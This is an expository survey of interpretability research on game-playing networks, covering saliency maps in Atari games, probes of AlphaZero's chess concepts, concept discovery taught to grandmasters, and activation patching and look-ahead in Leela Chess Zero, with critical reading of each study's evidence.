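An expert can understand why a strategy works and still refuse to use it. In 2022 Meta presented Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. Players traditionally rely on armies when they control Germany, but Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving Germany's western border weak. France could have invaded, but most players controlling France didn't, because they did not see a German fleet as a threat.

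Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, gave this explanation to Dharna and colleagues. Zijlstra called the opening extremely effective and suspected that experienced players could raise their average results with it, but won't play it in full because it risks losing games that would otherwise go well. Zijlstra took a milder lesson from the program and now moves into safe areas such as Scandinavia when under attack, rather than prioritizing the defense of home territory.

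Zijlstra could understand the opening and still be reluctant to play it. Training raised Diplodocus's average result, whereas a human player may also care about avoiding disasters. A study that measured only whether experts copied the opening would miss what Zijlstra had learned.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a screen that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small area, measure how much the output changes, and repeat across the screen. This method needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Other methods use calculations inside the network but produce a similar picture.

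In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps can highlight a gap in the wall, but this is poor evidence that the agent aims at gaps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) moved the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned a general idea of a gap, the highlight should have moved with it. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. It also changed when the researchers mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The agent may still aim at some gaps, since the test measured the highlight and not where the agent sent the ball.

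Atrey and colleagues ran another test in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps strongly highlighted the score displayed on the screen. They altered the displayed number in four ways. The agent's play worsened by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The maps correctly identified something the agent used, but they did not show how the agent used it or how much changing it would hurt play.

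Researchers rarely made such checks. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about game-playing agents. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. Their experiments covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't show that every map misleads. The results are still a good reason to test whatever a map suggests.

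Maps may still help people play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a study in which chess players solved puzzles using maps made by different methods. The players' accuracy and speed depended on the method. A map that helps someone find a good move could still misrepresent how the network found it.

### Readable programs

Another approach is to describe play with short rules that people can read. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, turned seven familiar tactics into logical rules that suggest moves, and tested them on 325,830 positions from online games. The table gives three of the rules, with scores for how far their suggestions fell short of the best move according to two programs. One of the programs, Maia, imitates human players, and the version used here plays at about beginner level.

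| Rule | Positions where it applied | Shortfall, judged by Stockfish | Shortfall, judged by Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork: attack the king and another piece | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Pin: stop a piece from moving without exposing its king | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Discovered threat: move one piece so that another attacks | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Random legal moves | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

All seven rules did worse than random moves by Stockfish's evaluations, but five did better by Maia's. Krishnan and Martens therefore conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play. The comparison is uneven because each rule was scored only on the positions where it applied. A fork, for example, is possible mostly in sharp positions, where a wrong move is more damaging. Even so, these readable rules are far from describing expert chess.

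In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) learned similar rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. On 100 unseen examples, the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, as measured with Stockfish. The paper adopts a definition of interpretability that requires people to be able to predict a model's behaviour, but leaves tests of the rules' interpretability to future work.

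*GENSTRAT* (2026) ran a test of this kind on simpler strategies, 100 game-playing programs written by a language model. The researchers produced a plain-language description of each program, and independent readers using only these descriptions correctly predicted the program's move in all 755 sampled situations. However, these strategies were already written as readable code, and a trained network has no such code to paraphrase.

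Press and Golubev tried to describe what strong chess programs prefer. They asked language models to write short Python functions that return "true" for positions after Stockfish's best move and "false" for positions after a weaker one. The researchers gave the models eight example positions and tested each function on 24 new ones. Eight of the new positions were *near misses*, reached by playing the best move and later making a mistake that lost the advantage. These exposed rules such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which separated the examples but had little to do with which side was better off.

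A rule's score was its lowest accuracy on any of three groups: good positions, bad positions and near misses. When asked directly, Claude Fable 5 wrote rules that averaged 3.1 per cent. The researchers then had the model build a collection of rules over 100 rounds, keeping those that were true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Rules chosen from this collection averaged 29.6 per cent, the best result of any model.

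The improvement is large, but the score is still low. A rule that answered at random for each position would average about 35 per cent, because its accuracy would be near one half in all three groups. The learned rules are more informative than this comparison suggests, because a rule that gets every good and bad position right but every near miss wrong scores zero. Press and Golubev also found that higher-scoring collections tended to agree more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better.

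Fifteen titled chess players then made 232 choices between pairs of explanations. They preferred the higher-scoring explanation 60.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 49.8 to 71.5 per cent). When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. Experts' preferences are therefore a weak guide to how well an explanation works in new positions. Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether a rule reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

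### Predicting new cases

An explanation of a learned strategy should predict the agent's behaviour in cases that nobody used to build the explanation. Without this requirement, an observer can always find a reason that fits the moves they have already seen. The claim about gaps in Breakout fitted the original screen but failed on the altered screens.

The new cases must also be ones where competing explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose one commentator says Move 37 was strong because it built influence in the centre, and another says it was strong because it limited White's territory on the side. A researcher could edit the position to remove one benefit and keep the other, then check whether the program still chose the move. Testing more positions with both benefits would not help decide between the two explanations.

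Ordinary test positions may also miss the failures that matter most. The explanation "KataGo correctly judges which groups are safe" would predict its play well in almost any normal game but fail when a ring of stones was in danger. An explanation meant to reveal failures has to predict which positions the program will misplay, and researchers then have to test them.

People must also be able to make the predictions from the explanation, without running the program, as GENSTRAT's readers did. Accurate prediction alone is not enough, because a copy of the network would pass all of these tests.

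## Reading concepts from game-playing networks

Chess players explain positions with concepts such as material, mobility and king safety. AlphaZero learned without seeing a human game, so its network might represent chess in a completely different way. If the network does represent these concepts, people may be able to explain its evaluations in familiar terms. Researchers test for a concept by fitting a *probe*, a small model trained to recover the concept from the network's activations.

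### How a probe works

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed a chess network with 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. To probe for material balance, a researcher first writes a function that gives every position a number, such as +3 when the player to move is a knight ahead. The researcher then runs many positions through the network, records the activations $\mathbf{z}$ after one block, and fits a weighted sum to the numbers:

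$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

Fitting adjusts the probe's weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$ and leaves the network's parameters fixed. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which sets most of the weights to zero. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful model might compute the material balance from the locations of the pieces, even if AlphaZero's network had not.

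The researchers then score the probe on new positions:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - g)^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $c$ is the true value of the concept in a position and $\bar{c}$ is its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a player is in check, the score is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0. An accuracy of 90 per cent then becomes 0.8.

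McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games. Their concepts included the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions.

### What to compare a probe with

A high probe score alone is weak evidence that the network has learned a concept. The board position already determines the value of every concept, so the network can't add information about a concept. It can only make that information easier to extract, just as unscrambling a photograph makes a face easier to recognise.

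McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted the same probes to the raw input and to an untrained network with random parameters. If a probe does as well on either of these, its result can't be attributed to training. For example, a probe can count each side's pieces from the raw input. They also fitted probes to predict random numbers, to check that the probes could not fit arbitrary targets, and these probes scored zero.

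In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used another control for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. They scrambled the cells of every board in the same way and fitted new probes to the network's activations on the scrambled boards. Scrambling preserves all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. If probes for a concept were 95 per cent accurate on real boards and 70 per cent on scrambled ones, only the 25-point difference, called *selectivity*, would count as evidence that the network represents the concept.

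### Where and when chess concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes after every block and at many points in a training run of one million steps. Many concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000, when the probes' accuracy began to rise quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. From step 64,000, a probe after the tenth block predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an $r^2$ above 0.75. A second training run produced similar results.

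Some concepts became harder to read in later blocks. Probes predicted Stockfish's measure of threats best fairly early in the network and much less well towards the end. The network may use threats to compute something else and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Several pawn concepts were hard to read in any block, perhaps because a probe with few non-zero weights can't cover all the squares where pawns may stand.

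McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 that the probe rated too favourably for White, White could capture Black's queen. Many of these were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore the coming capture because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle and rely on the network's evaluation.

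To see which concepts go with a high evaluation, the researchers also predicted the value head's output from a few of Stockfish's measures. Material began to matter at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility at about step 32,000. The piece values eventually settled close to those in beginners' books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, independently reached similar conclusions. According to the longer preprint, he studied samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network before seeing the other results. He found that the version from step 16,000 lost because it misjudged material. The version from step 32,000 had largely corrected this but judged attacks on the king less well than its successor.

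Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play, but the evidence for this is weaker. The version from step 64,000 outperformed the one from step 32,000 by 365 Elo points in ten tactical openings and by 343 in ten positional ones. With so few openings, the choice of openings alone could explain the 22-point difference.

### AlphaZero's openings and human history

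Material is also among the first things that human beginners learn, but AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with White moving the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and gradually narrowed its choice.

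McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by its *entropy*, which is 0 bits if every game starts with the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 possible first moves are equally common. In human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. In each of three AlphaZero training runs, it fell from about 4.32 bits to between 2.76 and 3.02.

The two histories move in opposite directions partly because they began differently. A network with random parameters favours no particular opening, so its range of first moves almost inevitably narrows with training. The early human record is also thin, with only 135 games from before 1800.

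The Berlin defence is a reply to the Ruy Lopez opening that human experts long considered slightly inferior, until Kramnik made it fashionable at the top level. Two of four AlphaZero runs came to prefer it, giving it a probability of about 90 per cent. The other two preferred the traditional reply almost as strongly. Since runs trained the same way can settle on different openings, the runs don't show a single natural order in which players must discover chess.

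### A readable concept may go unused

None of these scores shows that the concepts affect AlphaZero's moves. The network could compute a concept as a by-product, without using it to choose moves. A probe may also detect something that accompanies the concept. For example, a probe for king safety could be responding partly to whether the queens are still on the board. McGrath and colleagues accept that their method measures correlation, not causation.

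Changing the position to remove one concept rarely solves this problem, because removing one chess concept often changes others. Suppose a queen shields its king from an enemy rook, which could capture the queen. Moving the queen out of the rook's path removes the threat to the queen but puts the king in check. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly, but this may create a combination of activations that no real position produces, and the network's response might reveal little about normal play.

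Lovering and colleagues studied the behaviour of an AlphaZero-style program on a 9 × 9 Hex board, testing it on nine concepts that players teach beginners. The simplest is the *bridge*, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces. The researchers built 100 test boards for each concept. On a bridge board, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it replies in the other.

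By the end of training, the program reliably used bridges and the other connecting patterns to win, and probes could detect these patterns in its network. Play usually improved before probe accuracy did. This order makes sense because the network learns from the search, which can find a winning reply before the network recognises the pattern.

Probes detected the concept of *dead cells*, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, less well. The trained program still wasted moves on dead cells in about a quarter of the tests. The reward does little to discourage these moves, since wasting one in a game that is already won doesn't lower the reward.

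The Hex results show that the program can represent a concept and can play in accordance with it, but not that its play depends on the representation. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the program misplays a bridge when its network fails to represent one. A program could also pass all the tests of connecting patterns by following a simpler rule, such as blocking any chain that is about to win.

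*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, reports a more direct test on AlphaZero's chess network. The researchers used sets of 100 puzzles, each with a strategic theme, and found a vector $\mathbf{v}$ in the network's activations for each theme. They then mixed some of that vector into the activations while the network solved the puzzles:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z} + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

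$\alpha$ controls how much the activations change, and $\beta$ was usually 0.01. Changing the activations could make the network solve more puzzles on the theme, and vectors that identified their theme more accurately helped more. This is evidence that the vectors can influence AlphaZero's moves, but weaker evidence that AlphaZero relies on them in normal play, because a network may respond to an artificial signal that it seldom produces itself. Tracing a particular move through the network requires finer interventions, such as activation patching.

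### Language models that learn noughts and crosses

A network can also represent a fact clearly without acting on it. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models to play noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning without self-play. A program computed the best moves in every position, and the models earned reward for choosing one of them.

The researchers then gave the models boards that can't arise in a legal game. Probes separated these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, but the models went on suggesting ordinary moves. Most impossible boards have too many noughts or too many crosses, so the probes may have detected a wrong count rather than a general idea of legality. In either case, the models' activations contained information that didn't affect their play.

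Nagar and Tan asked whether training had taught the models to reason about the game or to exploit patterns in the prompt. In positions with at least five legal moves, the best model chose a best move 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for random play. But its accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words. It also chose matching moves on rotated or reflected versions of a board only slightly more than half the time, even when all the versions had been in its training data.

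Training made the stage of the game much more prominent inside the network, while forks, forced blocks and symmetry remained faint. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models mostly became better at using what the prompt already stated. The behavioural results support this conclusion better than the internal ones do, because a concept can affect a move without being prominent. According to the abstract, training neither added nor removed information about concepts, but changed which of them dominated. The models are also small, so the result may not hold for today's leading large models.

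### Testing concepts without familiar openings

A probe trained on ordinary chess may succeed because the same openings keep producing the same arrangements of pieces. Chess960 can test this because it shuffles the pieces on the back row before each game, which makes memorised openings useless. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six strategic concepts, and had strong players label them. They probed a transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but does far worse at Chess960.

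Probes trained on ordinary positions became less accurate on the new ones. The best type of probe's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for *knight outposts*, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge, and from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for control of the centre. Lomasov and colleagues summarise the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but their detailed results show smaller losses of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6 across all six concepts and three types of probe.

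They take this as a sign that the network memorises patterns and lacks abstract concepts. But the probes were also trained on ordinary chess, so the problem may lie in the probes. A probe that relied on a feature that accompanies outposts in ordinary games would fail in Chess960 even if the network represented outposts perfectly. New probes trained only on Chess960 also did poorly, but they were trained on at most 240 positions. A larger set of labelled positions would help separate these explanations.

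The concepts were also harder to read in deeper layers, where accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues describe these layers as increasingly alien. The later layers may simply have already used the concepts and now mainly represent the choice of move, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for threats in AlphaZero. The influence of deeper layers can also vary. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that it increased when a network that imitates human players received a higher skill setting.

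### Searching for concepts that people lack

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero might have and human players might not (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the network had learned only recently.

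In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. The researchers assumed that a concept motivates the preferred line, and that some vector $\mathbf{v}$ in the network's activations represents it. They looked for the simplest vector that scores the preferred line at least as high as an inferior one at every step $t$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

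Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ are the activations along the preferred and inferior lines, and $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The formula as written allows a vector of zeros, so a working version needs a small positive margin between the two sides. The problem is *convex*, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

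This produces many vectors, including some that describe familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these.

- **Teachability:** They collected other positions whose preferred lines fitted the same vector. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, and trained it on some of them. A useful concept should help this student on the remaining positions more than training on random positions would. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
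- **Novelty:** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a vector only if patterns of activation from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed a further 27.1 per cent of those that remained.

Together, the filters keep about 18 of every 1,000 candidates. A pattern that passes the novelty filter is unusual in human games but not necessarily new to people, since experts might understand an idea but rarely reach positions where it applies.

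### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and the lines behind them, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

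| Player (anonymous) | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

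Even so, Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles on this concept had in common. They describe it loosely as a mixture of improving one's pieces, restricting the opponent and exploiting weaknesses. If the players learned the concept, they learned it from examples, without a definition anyone could check.

The trial is too small to settle whether they learned it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes would be about one in 18. The paper calls the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight rises, two falls and whole numbers of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3, which makes the result much less certain.

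Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random between the two tests, so the later ones may also have been easier. The grandmasters might have learned a general lesson, such as to consider moves that look unnatural, instead of the particular concepts. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely look for surprising moves. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

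The student-network experiment could separate specific from general learning because some students trained on random positions. The grandmaster trial had no such comparison. A stronger trial would have a second group of players study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, then give both groups the same final test.

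## Tracing how a network chooses a move

To test whether a network uses the information a probe reads from it, researchers change something inside the network and see whether its choice of move changes. They have done this most thoroughly with Leela Chess Zero, usually without its tree search, so the policy head chooses a move after a single pass through the network.

### Four methods on one position

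*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its methods with a position that White can win only by moving a knight to g6. A black pawn has to capture the knight, and White's rook then gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, White would have lost the knight for nothing.

Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine g6 and h4 individually. Each layer has an *attention* part, which moves information between squares, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each square on its own. As Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chessformer*, the policy head scores a move from the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

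*Activation patching* uses a second position that differs from the original in one small detail, here on h6, and has a different best move. The researchers run the network on both positions, then run it on the original again with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If the knight move becomes much less likely, the replaced activations held information the network needed. In this example, h6 matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle ones and g6 in the late ones.

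*Ablation* sets part of the network to zero, such as the connection that carries information from h4 to g6. It doesn't need a second position, but it can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play.

The *logit lens* feeds the activations from a middle layer into the policy head to show which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela and tried it on a similar puzzle, where a knight sacrifice on g3 forces mate. Captures ranked highest in the early layers, checks at layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

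A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. In *sparse decomposition*, researchers address this by training a much wider replacement for one part of the network. The replacement learns to reproduce that part's output while using only a few active units, called *features*, at a time. One feature might be active on h4 whenever a rook could give check there. Researchers can then remove or strengthen that feature and see how this affects the network's move.

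### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of the network did not. In 83 per cent of these hard puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the first move went to, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The difference is mainly because so many of the hard puzzles begin with a sacrifice. The results below were weaker for the hard puzzles in which the opponent replies on a different square.

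They also used the weaker network to choose the altered positions for patching. They picked alterations that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little effect on the weaker network's, so the experiment is less likely to pick up simple rules of thumb.

They measured each effect as a change in the *log odds* of the winning move, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. Patching the square of the player's follow-up move, such as h4, in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. Its effect averaged 0.55, even though it was the largest of 61 values in each puzzle.

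The attention part of each layer has 24 *heads*. Each head has a table of 4,096 weights that set how much information every square receives from every other. In head L12H12, the largest weight often connects the follow-up square to the first move's landing square, for example from h4 to g6. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

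Other heads link squares according to how pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the follow-up was a rook move to h4, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the rook's starting square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles that continue after the follow-up move. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

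They also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up move would land, given where the first move lands. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random parameters. A trained but weaker network would be a more demanding comparison.

The interventions are better evidence of look-ahead than the probe, because they show that the choice of the first move depends on information stored at the square of a later move. They also identify part of the route the information takes. They don't show how the network calculates the follow-up move, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. The researchers also couldn't explain why the squares of the opponent's replies mattered so little, though the replies may have been obvious in these puzzles.

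### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the player's third and fourth moves. The fourth is the seventh move in the sequence, counting both sides' moves. Probes predicted the fourth move's destination square poorly, but better than they did from a random network.

Patching the square of the third move had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the player's second move and the player's third move went somewhere else. The effect was barely visible when the third move landed on a new square that the opponent had just moved to. L12H12 responded to the same capture patterns at different depths, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism instead of having a separate one for each future move.

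Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network rated two good first moves almost equally. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines.

As Cruz says, these results do not settle whether the network calculates moves or recognises patterns. The pieces in the current position already determine whether a rook's mate on h4 would work, so a network that had learned thousands of mating patterns could also store the relevant one on h4. Patching that square would then disrupt the pattern. L12H12 matters more in lines that lead to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. This specialisation fits a collection of learned patterns at least as well as one general calculation. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar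 patterns would sometimes give the wrong answer.

### Winning moves that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to choose moves from each layer of Leela as if it were the last. In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to only 1,117 after layer 11, then reached 2,268 at the final output. But the last layers don't improve every choice. The researchers collected 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first and the final output did not.

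In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles the network got wrong, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. The network could still predict the rest of the winning line, since the researchers included a puzzle only if the network gave each later move a probability above 50 per cent once the correct first move had been played.

The network has 15 layers and its preferred move changes between them, so a middle layer might rank the right move first by luck. To check this, the researchers repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the same single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe found the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network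 solved. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer, so the final feed-forward part displaced it. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the forgotten puzzles, although it could account for some of them.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They measured how each layer's favoured moves affected parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, and found that later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then calculated the direction of change in the activations that would strengthen the preference for reducing threats. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction after layer 13 made the network choose the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

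The researchers had chosen the layer and strength of this change using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, so the result doesn't come from tuning on the forgotten puzzles. On that separate set, the network solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions did not produce comparable gains.

The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety affects these choices, but weaker evidence that the change released solutions the network had already found. The changed network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and these account for nearly half of the 519 gains, going by the published percentages. Winning moves in puzzles are often aggressive, so any push towards aggression could help. Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection and found that changing the threat-related concepts helped more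 than their association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict. But this test also used puzzles, and the same change might weaken the network in ordinary games, where safe moves are more often right.

Poor training targets don't explain the failures. When the researchers tested the forgotten puzzles with the search used in Leela's training, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the winning move. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to prefer that move.

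The full engine usually corrects the mistake if it has time to search. The next table shows the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the winning move, first with the normal policy and then with the policy read from the second-to-last layer.

| Search limit, in positions | Normal policy | Policy from second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
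| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles. Search helps because Leela's value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's own choice in 97.0 per cent of cases. Removing the last layer would not be a good general fix, though, because the second-to-last layer ranks the winning move first in only 76.7 per cent of the puzzles that the full network solves.

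### Splitting a whole network into features

Patching and ablation can locate important information, but researchers still have to work out what it is. To do this, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed every layer of a newer Leela network. They replaced each feed-forward part with a *transcoder*, which has 16,384 possible features and allows 30 to be active on each square. For the attention parts they used Lorsa, which splits the heads into 16,384 much simpler ones that each carry a single number between squares.

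To explain a particular move, researchers removed features one at a time and measured how much the move's probability changed. They kept the most influential features, then measured how much removing each one affected the features in later layers. The results form a graph of which features influence the move and which later features they affect.

Three chess players rated a sample of features and ordinary units from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which. The consistency score measures how reliably each one responded to one kind of situation.

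| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| The network's own feed-forward units | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The features were much easier to interpret than the original units, but most were fairly simple. Lin and colleagues wrote explicit rules for some of them. A feature for enemy knights matched its rule every time, but a feature for squares where the player's queen or rook could give check matched its rule on only 64.5 per cent of the squares where it was active.

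Lin and colleagues' main example is a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and ranked it second, behind a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8 per cent. Such mistakes are unusual for this network, which solved 99.6 per cent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles without search. Lin and colleagues changed the position or the network in several ways and recorded the effect on the mating move.

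| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features that carry the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Mark h7 as defended by the enemy rook | 9.3% |
| Take White's own pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Leave the pawn on the board but remove the feature that detects it | 90.6% |

Marking h7 as defended lowers the probability, as it should, because Black could then capture the queen. The effect of the pawn on g2 is surprising because the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn had almost the same effect as removing the feature that detects it, which is strong evidence that information about the pawn lowered the probability.

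Lin and colleagues explain that the network overestimated the importance of the pawn's defensive role. Their evidence for the steps between the pawn feature and the choice of move is weaker. The pawn feature affects another feature connected with exchanging queens, but directly suppressing that second feature raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points. Copying a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by 3.2 points. The effect they set out to explain is more than 60 points, so it remains mostly unknown how the pawn influences the choice.

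The graphs also suggest that the network handles candidate moves largely in parallel. For the two highest-ranked moves in a position, the lists of the 100 most influential features overlapped by 7 per cent on average (features in both lists divided by features in either), compared with 0.17 per cent for random lists.

### Are the replacements faithful?

Features are part of the replacement, so their labels describe Leela only to the extent that the replacement computes what Leela does. Lin and colleagues report that each of their replacements explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the original output. The fit was worst for attention in the middle layers, where Jenner and colleagues found information about follow-up moves.

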